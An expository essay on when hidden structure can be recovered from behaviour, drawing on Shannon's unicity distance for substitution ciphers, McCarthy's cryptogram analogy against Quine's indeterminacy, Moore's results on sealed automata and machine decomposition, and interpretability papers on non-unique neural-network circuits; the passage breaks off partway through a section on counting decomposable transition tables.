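# When Hidden Structure Can Be Recovered from Behaviour: Underdetermination of Interpretation and the Cryptanalysis Analogy

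## What it means to recover hidden structure from behaviour

Codebreakers, linguists, psychologists and engineers often have to infer a system's internal structure from its behaviour. The hidden structure is whatever they cannot observe directly, such as the key of a cipher, the grammar of an unknown language, the states of a sealed machine, or the goals behind a person's choices. Researchers now face the same task with artificial neural networks, programs that run on millions or billions of numbers ("weights") set by a training process rather than by a programmer. In all these cases, the difficulty is that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour.

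Two programs can compute the same result in different ways. Suppose each takes a whole number $n$ and returns the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + n$. The first starts a running total at 0 and uses a loop to add each number from 1 to $n$. The second multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and halves the result. Given 4, the first computes $0+1+2+3+4$ and the second computes $4 \times 5 / 2$, and both return 10. Because they agree for every $n$, someone who can only enter numbers and read the answers cannot tell which program is running.

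### The basic terms

Underdetermination means that the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopper who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. She could not have bought six oranges, which would have cost twelve dollars, but if she bought some of each fruit, she could have bought anywhere from one to four oranges. Counting all the fruit would show which combination she bought, since the four possibilities total nine, eight, seven and six pieces.

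No such count helps with the two programs, because they are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every possible input. When chance plays a part, statisticians compare probability distributions instead of single outputs. In the notation of *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021), a model has a parameter $\theta$ (the bias of a coin, say), each value of $\theta$ gives a distribution $P^{\theta}$ over the data, and two values are observationally equivalent if $P^{\theta_1} = P^{\theta_2}$. If no two different values are equivalent, the parameter is identifiable, meaning that enough evidence would determine it within a stated class of candidates. This may take more evidence than anyone will ever have. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), which deals with recovering the hidden variables behind a stream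 of data, states its guarantees for a model that fits infinite data perfectly.

Behaviour can determine the answer to one question about a hidden structure without determining the whole structure. Four baskets are consistent with the bill, but each holds an even number of apples, so we can tell that the number is even without knowing which basket is the right one. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) turns this into a criterion for identification, in the sense of Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950). The data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every structure that would generate those data, even if the structures differ in other ways.

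Often the evidence narrows the candidates to a family whose members differ only in some named, harmless way. The structure is then "unique up to" that difference. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) gives an example from economics, in which one equation makes an unknown function equal to the sum of two others. Multiplying all three functions by the same positive number, then adding a constant to each of the last two and the sum of those constants to the first, preserves the equation and leaves the data unchanged. The paper also proves that any structure that satisfies the equation and generates the same data can be obtained from the true one by such a change. The functions are therefore unique up to location and scale, much as a temperature is unique up to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

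A symmetry is a change to the hidden structure that leaves all observable behaviour the same. We cannot tell from the data whether a symmetry is harmless. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton believed in absolute rest, so to him the difference was real. For the summing programs, whether a symmetry is harmless depends on the purpose. Renaming the variable that holds the running total changes nothing anyone cares about. Replacing the loop with the formula makes no difference to a user who wants sums, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the program works.

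### Why an interpretation may fail to be unique

Suppose an observer enters 1, 2 and 3 and gets back 1, 3 and 6. The rule $n(n+1)/2$ fits, but so does $n(n+1)/2 + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$, because the extra term is zero at all three points. These three trials are too little evidence to choose between the two rules, but a fourth at $n = 4$ would be enough, because the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 16.

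The choice between loop and formula fails for another reason. More trials don't help, because no trial of that kind could distinguish the two programs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on how researchers should test explanations of neural networks, separates estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error comes from limited samples, and ordinary statistical care reduces it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, a problem that better error bars do not remove. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations rather than an arbitrary one.

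Recovery can fail in a third way, when the set of candidate rules is too broad. After the trial at 4, an observer who allows any rule can multiply the extra term by $(n-4)$ to get a new rival that fits all four outputs but gives the wrong output at 5. The observer can repeat this after every further trial, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. An observer who allows only quadratic formulas, $an^2 + bn + c$, needs just the first three outputs to identify the rule.

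The problem gets worse when the interpreter can also choose freely how to read the system. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for a map that translates the network's internal activity into the steps of the algorithm, then swaps internal values and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. In experiments on working out who receives something in a sentence, the match reached 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A perfect score is no evidence about the network when the map is flexible enough to supply the structure by itself.

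More evidence and a narrower class of candidates can therefore both reduce the number of perfect fits. *The Dead Salmons* notes that, as long as some candidate fits perfectly, additional questions can only shrink the set of perfect fits and additional candidates can only enlarge it. But narrowing the class, unlike adding evidence, requires assuming that the true rule is among the candidates that remain, and a unique answer that depends on this assumption is wrong if the assumption is false. For example, if the true rule is a cubic, an observer who considers only quadratics will get a unique but wrong answer from three outputs.

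An answer can be unique and still be too hard to find. The product of two large primes has only one pair of prime factors, but recovering them may be far beyond any available computer. McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* similarly divides the subject into an epistemological part, which covers the facts an observer can get at with given opportunities to observe, and a heuristic part, which covers the search for solutions. Finding one good interpretation quickly also doesn't show that it is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list all the candidate circuits (parts of a network that might carry out a task) in a large model. Existing methods instead judge components one at a time. The paper's own experiments used networks small enough to list every candidate, and found many competing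 ones.

### Kinds of evidence

A claim that no evidence could distinguish between rival explanations is always about a particular kind of evidence. The weakest kind is passive observation, in which the observer records what happens without intervening. Suppose children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground. Observing this correlation doesn't show whether the games cause the aggression, aggressive children seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, causes both, because all three explanations predict it.

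Whether hidden structure can be recovered depends as much on what the records leave out as on how the system works. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes an epidemic in which health workers record only some of the contacts between people. Different combinations of the infection rate inside the group and the infection rate from outside can then produce the same records. Better contact tracing might separate the two rates without any change in the disease.

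Choosing the inputs gives stronger evidence than passive observation. An experimenter who randomly chooses which children play the games can separate the first explanation from the other two, because the random choice does not depend on a child's temper or on who bullies whom. The theory of causal models makes this precise. *A Combinatorial Solution to Causal Compatibility* (2019) gives an example in which passive observation cannot distinguish a structure where one thing directly causes another from one where both share a hidden cause. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) describes models that predict the same passive observations but different results when someone intervenes.

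The strongest kind is access to a program's internals, either to inspect them or to change them. Suppose we run the loop program with $n = 4$, pause it after it has added 1 and 2, and change its running total from 3 to 100. It then returns 107 instead of 10. The formula program has no running total to change, so this intervention distinguishes the two programs even though they give the same output for every input.

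Full access to a system's internals does not always settle which description of it is right, because identifying the right one still depends on which descriptions are considered. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (true when one of two inputs is true but not both). Although they could observe and manipulate every neuron, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and more than one algorithm that passed the tests. In large networks, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes, an analysis may find one genuine cause of a behaviour and miss others.

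### The cryptogram and the case against it

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought the worry about endless rival interpretations was mostly idle, and he argued by analogy with ciphers. A message in cipher also has countless conceivable readings, but McCarthy (1979) remarked in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that solvers almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short, even though they never prove that theirs is the only one. He expected the same of the beliefs one might attribute to a machine. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) added that double interpretations are rare and arise only where the problem has some symmetry. For ciphers, he could appeal to the "unicity distance" of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which is the length of ciphertext at which the expected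 number of wrong but sensible solutions falls to about zero. He had no such calculation for machines, so he had not shown that the analogy held for them.

The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson held the opposing view, that rival interpretations of a speaker's language are always available and nothing objective picks out the right one. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine meant that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not that the evidence is too thin or the translator too limited. This goes further than observational equivalence, in which either the loop or the formula is in fact running, even though the person typing numbers cannot tell which.

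Some philosophers strongly dispute a broader claim related to Quine's, that evidence must always underdetermine scientific theories. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls it "little more than speculation" and attributes it to a poor account of how evidence supports theories. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories equivalent today may not stay so, because new instruments change what people can observe. For example, a stopwatch can distinguish the summing programs, because the loop takes longer as $n$ grows. Defenders of the thesis answer that a theory's equivalent rival can change over time, as long as there is always one.

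McCarthy's and Quine's claims are compatible in at least some cases. McCarthy claims that a second sensible reading almost never turns up, while Quine claims that someone could always construct one. These could both be true of the same system if every constructed rival came from the original by a symmetry. The dispute would then be about whether that symmetry is harmless. To assess a particular dispute, one has to ask what is hidden, what the observer sees, which candidates count, and which differences the observer cannot detect. For the summing programs, the conclusion depends on how these questions are answered.

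| What is hidden | What the observer sees | Which candidates count | Which differences stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule from $n$ to the output | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Quadratic formulas | None |
| The rule from $n$ to the output | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Any rule at all | Whatever the rule does elsewhere |
| The steps of the program | Every output | The loop and the formula | Loop or formula |
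| The steps of the program | Every output and the running time | The loop and the formula | None |

The last row holds only if there are two candidate programs. A third program could use the formula and then idle until the loop would have finished, and timing would not distinguish it from the loop.

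## How long a substitution cipher must be to have one solution

McCarthy's analogy starts from ciphers, where we can calculate roughly how much text it takes to rule out rival readings. The easiest case is the simple substitution cipher of newspaper puzzles, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute. The key is the list of substitutes. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives the example key XGUACDTBFHRSLMQVYZWIEJOKNP, in which X stands for A, G for B, and so on. Under this key, HELLO becomes BCSSQ.

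There are 26 possible substitutes for A, then 25 for B, and so on down to one for Z. That makes $26! = 26 \times 25 \times \dots \times 1$ keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Each key decrypts BCSSQ to five letters of which the third and fourth are the same and the rest all differ. BREAD doesn't have this pattern, so it cannot be the message. HAPPY and FUNNY fit as well as HELLO, so we can't tell from these five letters which one is the message.

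More text leaves fewer plausible solutions. Shannon traced this letter by letter with the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and took a passage beginning "creas", from the middle of "increases". He used tables of English letter combinations to work out how probable each of the 26 readings was. After three letters, four readings were still plausible. After four letters, two were left, and the wrong one, "pern", had a probability of 63 per cent, against 37 per cent for the right one, "crea". The fifth letter turned "pern" into "pernf" and left only "creas".

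### Entropy and redundancy

Nobody can list $26!$ readings this way, so Shannon estimated their number instead. He needed measures of how much freedom the key allows and how much of it the rules of English remove.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among $k$ equally likely options has $\log_2 k$ bits. If the sender picks the key at random, the key's entropy is $H(K) = \log_2(26!)$, or about 88.4 bits. When the options have unequal probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

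$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

A letter drawn at random from the alphabet carries $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7, bits of information. A letter in an English sentence carries far fewer, because the letters before it help a reader guess it. After q, for instance, the next letter is almost certainly u. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, uses 1.5 bits per letter for English. The difference, $4.7 - 1.5 = 3.2$ bits per letter, is the redundancy $D$.

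There are $26^n$, or about $2^{4.7n}$, strings of $n$ letters, and by Hellman's figure about $2^{1.5n}$ of them make sense as English. At 20 letters, that is about a billion sensible strings among $2 \times 10^{28}$. The sensible share is $2^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the redundancy in bits per letter, so each additional letter makes sensible strings about nine times rarer.

### Counting the wrong keys

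Suppose a solver has $n$ letters of ciphertext and tries every key. The right key gives the message. Each wrong key gives some other string, and if that string behaves like a random one, it makes sense with probability $2^{-nD}$. There are $2^{H(K)} - 1$ wrong keys, so the expected number of spurious keys (wrong keys that nevertheless give a sensible message) is

$$\left(2^{H(K)} - 1\right) \times 2^{-nD} \approx 2^{H(K) - nD}.$$

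Hellman gave the argument in this form. Shannon had reached the same threshold by tracking the solver's remaining uncertainty about the key. In his model, that uncertainty starts at $H(K)$ and falls by $D$ bits with each intercepted letter until it is nearly zero.

The expected number of spurious keys reaches one when the exponent is zero, at $n = H(K)/D$. This length is the unicity distance, and for English it is $88.4/3.2$, or about 28 letters. The number falls sharply around this length. Hellman's formula gives about 20 million spurious keys at 20 letters, but only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of even one at 40.

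Shannon also gave an informal explanation, in which the key allows the cryptogram some freedom and the requirement that the message make sense imposes conditions. Each additional letter adds conditions without adding freedom, so eventually only one key is left. The count therefore makes a second solution very improbable even when the solvers, like McCarthy's, have not looked for one.

The unicity distance can also be used to test doubtful solutions. Shannon advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and being highly suspicious if it is about that length or shorter. He mentions the ciphers that enthusiasts claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays, supposedly planted by Francis Bacon. These solutions relied on so little material, or so complicated a method, that the solver may have read the message into the text.

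### Why the estimates for English differ

Estimates of the unicity distance for English range from 20 to about 30 letters. Much of the disagreement is about how predictable English is. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, reports experimental values between 1.0 and 1.5 bits per letter and uses the midpoint, 1.25. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, a draft reply to the philosopher John Searle, estimates about one bit per letter.

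| Source | Bits per letter of English | Redundancy $D$ | $88.4/D$ | Length the source gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 2.4 | 2.3 | 38 | about 27 |
| Hellman | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28 | 28 |
| Stinson | 1.25 | 3.5 | 25 | 25 |
| McCarthy | 1.0 | 3.7 | 24 | about 20 |

Shannon put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.3 bits, because he counted only patterns that extend over about eight letters. With that value, the plain formula gives 38 letters. Shannon got 27 because he also corrected for the part of the key that a short message doesn't use. A typical 27-letter stretch of English contains only about 14 different letters, and keys that differ only in their substitutes for the other 12 produce the same cryptogram. Counting such keys as one reduces the effective key from 88.4 bits to about 60, and $60/2.3$ is about 26. Shannon also made a small adjustment because the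 first few letters of a text are harder to predict than later ones.

Hellman's calculation does not include the correction for unused letters, so it overstates the freedom of the key, which makes the estimated length too long. It also overstates the redundancy, which makes the estimate too short, since 3.2 bits per letter is an average over long texts and a short fragment gives a reader less context. Stinson warns that the estimate may be inaccurate for small $n$ for this reason. Hellman calls it "rather remarkable" that his 28 letters come so close to the 25 at which the American cryptologist William Friedman said that practically every such cryptogram could be solved, but some of that agreement may be luck, since the two errors partly offset each other.

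McCarthy's figure of 20 letters is probably too low. He gives no derivation for it, and his own estimate of English implies 24. Shannon compared his curve with the experimental data he could find, which put the threshold between 20 and 30 letters. At 30 letters there was nearly always one solution, while at 20 it was usually easy to find several. The difference doesn't affect McCarthy's argument, which only needs the threshold to be short compared with a page of text.

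The formula can be poor for very short texts, as the Caesar cipher shows. The cipher's key has 4.7 bits, so the unicity distance should be $4.7/3.2$, or about 1.5 letters. Pommerening (2000), in *Theoretical Security*, tried all 26 keys on the ciphertext FDHVDU and needed five letters before only "caesar" seemed to make sense, the same number Shannon needed for "creas". Pommerening suggests that the estimate of the number of sensible strings is very inexact at such lengths.

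### When more text does not help

The calculation assumes that the key has a fixed size, that the message is in ordinary language, that decrypting with a wrong key gives random-looking text, and that the solver knows the type of cipher. Any of these assumptions can be false, and in the worst cases the solution never becomes unique, however much text the solver has.

The one-time pad replaces the fixed key with a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Each letter of the key shifts one letter of the message. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the corresponding message letter, and subtracts 26 if the sum is more than 25. With the key HRGVLE, the message ATTACK becomes HKZVNO. But the key EGURAL, which the sender was equally likely to choose, turns DEFEND into HKZVNO too. Every other six-letter message also has a key that turns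 it into HKZVNO.

In the formula, $H(K)$ is now $4.7n$ instead of 88.4, so the expected number of spurious keys is about $2^{4.7n - 3.2n} = 2^{1.5n}$. This is the number of sensible messages of that length, and it grows as the text gets longer. Someone who intercepts the cryptogram gains no reasons to expect one message rather than another beyond those they already had. Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

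A cipher can have a unique solution even if its key grows with the message, as long as the key grows slowly enough. In a running-key cipher, the sender uses a passage from a book as the key instead of random letters. This key adds about 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter, while the redundancy of the message removes 3.2. Shannon reports that these ciphers usually have unique solutions.

Compression reduces the redundancy instead. A perfect compression program would remove everything predictable from a message before the sender enciphers it. Every string would then decompress into a sensible message, so $D$ would be zero and $H(K)/D$ infinite. Even a solver who knew exactly how the program worked could not recognise the right key. Hellman notes that perfect compression is impossible in practice but that even partial compression helps. Shannon suggested a pen-and-paper version, deleting as many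 vowels as the reader could restore, and estimated that it would make the unicity distance three or four times longer.

The solver also needs to know what a sensible message looks like. Shannon remarked that any guess about this would be worthless for a message between Martian invaders. Ordinary mistakes matter much less, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of sensible messages. Underestimating that number by a factor of a thousand causes an error of 10 bits, which about three more letters of English would offset.

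The assumption about random-looking strings is the subtlest, because it can fail even when the language has plenty of redundancy. Hellman invented a language in which every letter occurs three times in a row and each new letter is otherwise chosen at random, as in FFFXXXLLLAAA. Two letters out of three are completely predictable, which gives a redundancy of 3.1 bits per letter, almost the same as that of English, so the formula again gives about 28 letters. Yet a simple substitution cipher on this language never has a unique solution, because substitution is a symmetry of the language. Every wrong key produces another string of triples, and all such strings are equally good messages. A transposition cipher, which only reorders the letters, breaks up the triples, so a solver could look for the order that restores them.

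Redundancy therefore helps identify the key only if decrypting with a wrong key destroys it. Hellman proved that, when all keys and all sensible messages are equally likely, no cipher has fewer than $2^{H(K)-nD} - 1$ spurious keys on average. A text much shorter than the unicity distance must therefore leave many keys possible, but a text longer than that distance may still leave more than one. The bound applies to keys rather than messages, and many keys can give the same message.

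When the solver doesn't know the type of cipher, Shannon treats it as part of the key. If the cipher could equally well be any of three types with keys of similar size, this adds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits to the key, so the message must be about half a letter longer. Even a thousand types would add only about three letters. The problem arises when the solver has no list of types and can invent one to suit the text, because some rule will turn any ciphertext into any message of the same length, as HKZVNO shows. The Shakespeare enthusiasts had this freedom too, and should have counted every arbitrary step in their methods toward the length of the key.

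### The prisoner who is dead or strong

In his letter to Dennett, McCarthy included a cryptogram that seems to contradict his claim. The message is "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"), and the task is to find a second solution that makes equal sense. He doesn't give the answer, but changing one letter produces "Le prisonnier est fort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is strong, he said nothing").

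If the key replaces m with X and f with Q, the cryptogram contains one X and no Q, because m occurs once in the sentence and f never does. A second key, identical except that X stands for f and Q for m, deciphers every other letter as before but gives "fort" instead of "mort". Each sentence produces the same cryptogram under its own key, so a solver could not tell which was the original.

The sentence has 30 letters, which is past the unicity distance. With the English figures, the expected number of spurious keys at that length is about 0.005, so roughly one cryptogram in 200 should have one. (The redundancy of French will be a little different.) The formula goes wrong here because it treats the message produced by a spurious key as a random string. A random string of 30 letters almost never makes sense, but a sensible sentence with one letter changed quite often does. Keys that are almost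 right produce messages close to the original, so a solver should expect to find the spurious keys among them.

The average redundancy also does not show how unevenly the evidence is spread across letters. The solver can check i in five places and e, n and r in four places each. The only evidence about X is a single word, which could be "mort" or "fort". A little more text could decide between them. If the message continued "sa femme pleure" ("his wife is weeping"), the second key would turn "femme" into "meffe", which is not a French word, and the solver could reject that key.

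Codebreakers face the same situation whenever a few letters remain unidentified at the end. *Machine Identification of Words*, a note from the archives of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, considers a nearly solved cryptogram that contains the word NE.T. The solver has identified every letter except S and W, so the word could be NEST or NEWT. According to the note, a human should have little trouble choosing correctly, presumably from the context, and the note discusses how a machine might do so. The prisoner is a harder case because the context suits both words.

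So a cryptogram can determine a message as a whole before it determines every detail. In the French example, a solver recovers 29 of the 30 letters and knows that the message is about a prisoner who did not talk. A message on a quite different subject, such as the weather or the price of grain, is very unlikely to fit. A longer text makes such alternatives even less likely, but it may still contain a name that occurs once and includes a letter found nowhere else. Similarly, McCarthy concedes in the drafts of his reply to Searle that someone could probably alter a Chinese dictionary to change the meanings of a few rare words in a chapter of a novel, and the chapter would still make sense.

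McCarthy allowed for this in his letter to Dennett, where he says that some interpretations are "essentially determined except for some minor detail". But a detail can be important even if it changes few letters. The two French sentences differ in one letter out of 30, and that difference would matter to anyone planning to rescue the prisoner. McCarthy's wider purpose was to ascribe beliefs to machines, and the example suggests that a rival interpretation there could agree with the true one almost everywhere but differ on an important point.

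### Unique but out of reach

The unicity distance is the length of ciphertext at which only one solution remains, but it doesn't show how to find that solution. The argument assumes that the solver can try every key. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the key of a simple substitution cipher that way. People can solve these ciphers quickly because they can work out the key a few letters at a time.

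A solver can guess that the most common letter in the cryptogram stands for e, check how it combines with its neighbours, and drop the guess if the result looks wrong. Each test eliminates an enormous number of keys at once. Shannon estimated that counting letter frequencies in a 200-letter cryptogram reduces the uncertainty about the key from 26 decimal digits to about 14. If every test split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves, 88 tests would be enough to find the right key among the $26!$ possibilities.

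Whether such partial tests exist depends on the language as well as the cipher. Shannon imagined a language whose sensible messages, each 1,000 letters long, were chosen at random from all strings of that length. Such a language could have as much redundancy as English, and a cryptogram in it would have a unique solution. But no letter or pair of letters would be more common than any other, so the solver could not tell a partly correct key from a completely wrong one. Shannon thought the solver could then do little better than try the keys one by one, even against a simple cipher.

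Designers of practical ciphers aim for the same effect when messages are in ordinary language. Shannon recommended making every letter of the cryptogram depend on much of the key in a complicated way, so that a solver cannot test a small part of the key by itself. By the same formula, a modern cipher with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of about 40 letters of English. Its users send far more than that, so they rely for secrecy entirely on the work needed to find the one key that fits.

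More text can reduce the work of solving a simple substitution cipher as well as the number of possible solutions. Shannon sketched how this work changes with the length of the text. Just past the unicity distance there is usually one solution, but finding it takes a lot of work because the solver needs almost all the evidence in the text. As the text gets longer, the work falls quickly and then levels off. A solver with 300 letters will find the unique solution much sooner than one with 30.

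## Recovering the states and parts of a sealed automaton

A cipher solver usually knows the type of cipher and has only to find the key. An observer who can only press the buttons on a sealed machine and watch its lamp has more to infer: how many states the machine has, how they lead to one another, and whether they come from separate parts working together.

The simplest such machine is a finite automaton, which has finitely many states. In his *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975), McCarthy specifies an automaton by two functions, one that gives the new state from the old state and the input, and one that gives the output from the state. For a small machine, both fit in a table. The box below has one button, and its lamp is on at the start and after every third press.

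| State | Lamp | State after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 1 |
| 1 | off | 2 |
| 2 | off | 0 |

### From behaviour to states

Another box has six states, numbered 0 to 5. Each press moves it to the next state, and from 5 it returns to 0. Its lamp is on in states 0 and 3, so from outside it is indistinguishable from the three-state box.

An engineer with the six-state table could find the redundant states by first sorting the states by whether the lamp is on, which gives two groups, {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The engineer then checks whether a press sends all the members of a group to the same group. States 1 and 4 go to states where the lamp is off, while 2 and 5 go to states where it is on, so the larger group splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. No group splits after that. Treating each group as a single state turns the six-state box into the three-state one.

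The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, then the smallest machine that behaves the same way is unique, up to renaming the states. This machine is called the minimal automaton.

The result also holds for any deterministic machine with a known starting state, because we can define the states of the minimal automaton from button presses and lamp signals alone. Two histories of button presses, such as one press and four presses, lead to the same state exactly when every further sequence of presses produces the same lamp signals after either history. Any machine with the same behaviour therefore has the same classes of equivalent histories and needs at least one state for each class. A machine with exactly one state per class must match the minimal automaton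 state for state.

No experiment from outside can reveal that the six-state box tracks whether the number of presses is odd or even, because the lamp never depends on this. Nor can an experiment reveal a state that no sequence of presses reaches, such as one left over from an earlier design. These details would matter to someone repairing the box, though they don't matter for predicting the lamp.

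Uniqueness also depends on which machines count as candidates. If nondeterministic machines, in which the same input can lead to different states, are allowed, there can be several different smallest machines with the same behaviour. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, quoted in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022), treated an automaton as a black box that only answers yes or no. Robin Milner compared two automata that give the same answers, although one is deterministic and the other nondeterministic. The paper points out that Milner's experimenter cannot tell them apart because the boxes reveal only their answers.

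Knowing the whole table still doesn't guarantee that an observer can find out which state the box started in. Moore proved this with a four-state machine, and a simple version has buttons A and B and these states:

| State | Lamp | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | off | P | P |
| Q | off | L | P |
| R | off | P | L |
| L | on | L | L |

For every pair of these states, some experiment tells them apart. Button A separates P from Q, for example, and button B separates P from R. But suppose the lamp is off and the observer has only one copy of the box. If the observer presses A and the lamp stays off, the box started in P or R but is now in P, so no later experiment can show which it was. If the observer presses B first instead, P and Q can no longer be told apart. With two copies in the same starting state, the observer could press A on one and B on the other.

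### How much evidence the states require

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer has ruled out no machines in advance. A machine with more than a thousand states could match the three-state box for a thousand presses, counting them, and then leave the lamp off for ever. Curve fitting has the same difficulty, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

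A limit on the number of states removes these rivals. In a machine with $n$ states, if any sequence of presses distinguishes two states, then some sequence of at most $n-2$ presses does, provided that the observer reads the lamp before the first press and after each one. This is because sorting begins with at least two groups and can end with at most $n$, and each round before the last creates at least one more. To compare two machines of $n$ states each, we can put both in a single table of $2n$ states. If they agree on every sequence of up to $2n-2$ presses, they agree on all longer sequences too. For 16 states and two buttons, we would therefore only need to try every sequence of 30 presses, resetting the box each time, but there are about a billion of them.

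Counting the possible machines gives a much lower figure for the evidence required. A machine with 16 states and two buttons has 32 entries in its transition table. Each entry is one of 16 states, which takes 4 bits to specify, and the lamp adds one bit per state, for a total of $32 \times 4 + 16 = 144$ bits. The names of the states are arbitrary, and there are $16!$, or about $2^{44}$, ways to assign them, so about 100 bits remain. The lamp is either on or off, so each reading supplies at most one bit, and identifying such a machine takes at least about 100 readings in general.

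These 100 bits correspond to the 88 bits of the substitution key. However, 100 readings may not be enough, because some readings are predictable and some parts of the table are tested much more than others. If the observer presses buttons at random and the machine uses all 32 transitions equally often, on average about 1.3 of them will still be unused after 100 presses. The record doesn't show where an unused transition leads, so the observer may know nearly the whole machine and still be wrong about one button in one state. The missing entry is like the letter in McCarthy's French cryptogram that could be m or f.

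### From states to parts

A table soon becomes impractical. McCarthy remarks in his notes that even the smallest calculators have more than a million states, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of devices inside. Twenty on-off switches give a million states. A description in terms of parts can be far shorter, and it also lets us ask questions that a list of states doesn't, such as which part caused an event. McCarthy wanted to use systems of interacting automata to define causality and ability.

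In a parallel decomposition, two smaller machines receive the same inputs, neither reads the other's state, and their two states together determine the state of the whole machine. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns developed the theory of such decompositions, and *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) describes it as resting on closed partitions. A partition sorts the whole machine's states into groups. It is closed if each input sends all the members of a group to a single group, so the present group and the input determine the next group. The groups can then serve as the states of a smaller machine. Two closed partitions give a parallel decomposition if knowing a state's group in each is enough to identify the state.

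If the six-state counter displays its number, all six states are visible. Sorting them into even and odd gives a closed partition, because a press swaps even and odd. Sorting them by their remainder after division by 3 gives another. The pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} do not form a closed partition, because a press sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, and 1 and 2 are in different pairs. A press moves every state one place round the same circle, so the members of each group in a closed partition must be evenly spaced. This leaves only the even-odd partition, the remainder partition and two trivial ones (all the states together, or each by itself). The counter therefore splits into smaller parts in exactly one way, as a two-state counter and a three-state counter running in parallel. For example, state 4 is "even, remainder 1", and a press changes it to "odd, remainder 2", which is state 5.

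A box could have two hidden bits, $x$ and $y$, and a display that shows a different colour for each of their four combinations. Button A flips $x$, button B flips $y$, and button C flips both. We can define a third bit, $p$, that records whether $x$ and $y$ differ. Buttons A and B flip $p$, and C leaves it unchanged. Any two of the three bits determine the remaining one, so the box could equally well consist of $x$ and $y$, of $x$ and $p$, or of $y$ and $p$. Each bit responds to two of the three buttons, so even a preference for simple wiring doesn't favour any of these descriptions.

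This ambiguity comes from a symmetry, as McCarthy predicted for double interpretations in his letter to Dennett. Removing button C would make $x$ and $y$ the neater description, because each button would then affect only one part, but the other two descriptions would still fit every observation. The ambiguity is worse in larger machines. If the buttons can flip any combination of bits, there are 28 equally valid sets of bits for a three-bit machine and 840 for a four-bit machine.

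The number of answers also depends on what counts as a part. In a cascade, the second part can read the state of the first, as when one digit of a counter carries into the next. The six-state counter has one parallel decomposition but ten two-part cascades, because the second part can number its states differently depending on the state of the first. *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, 1965) laid the basis for a theorem that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite automaton. Finding such a cascade for a machine is therefore no evidence about how its builder made it.

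### Whether a second decomposition is likely

The six-state counter and the flipping box are small and tidy. To see what to expect from larger machines, we can count how many transition tables split into parts by chance. The figures below come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

Few tables with four states and two buttons split into two parts of two states each. A button sends each of the four states to one of four, so it has $4^4 = 256$ possible effects. If the table splits, its states can be arranged in a two-by-two grid, with one part for the rows and the other for the columns. Each part can respond to a button in $2^2 = 4$ ways, so $4 \times 4 = 16$ of the 256 effects fit a given grid. With two buttons, a random table fits that grid with probability $(16/256)^2 = 1/256$. There are three possible grids, so at most $3/256$ of the tables, or about 1.2 per cent, split.

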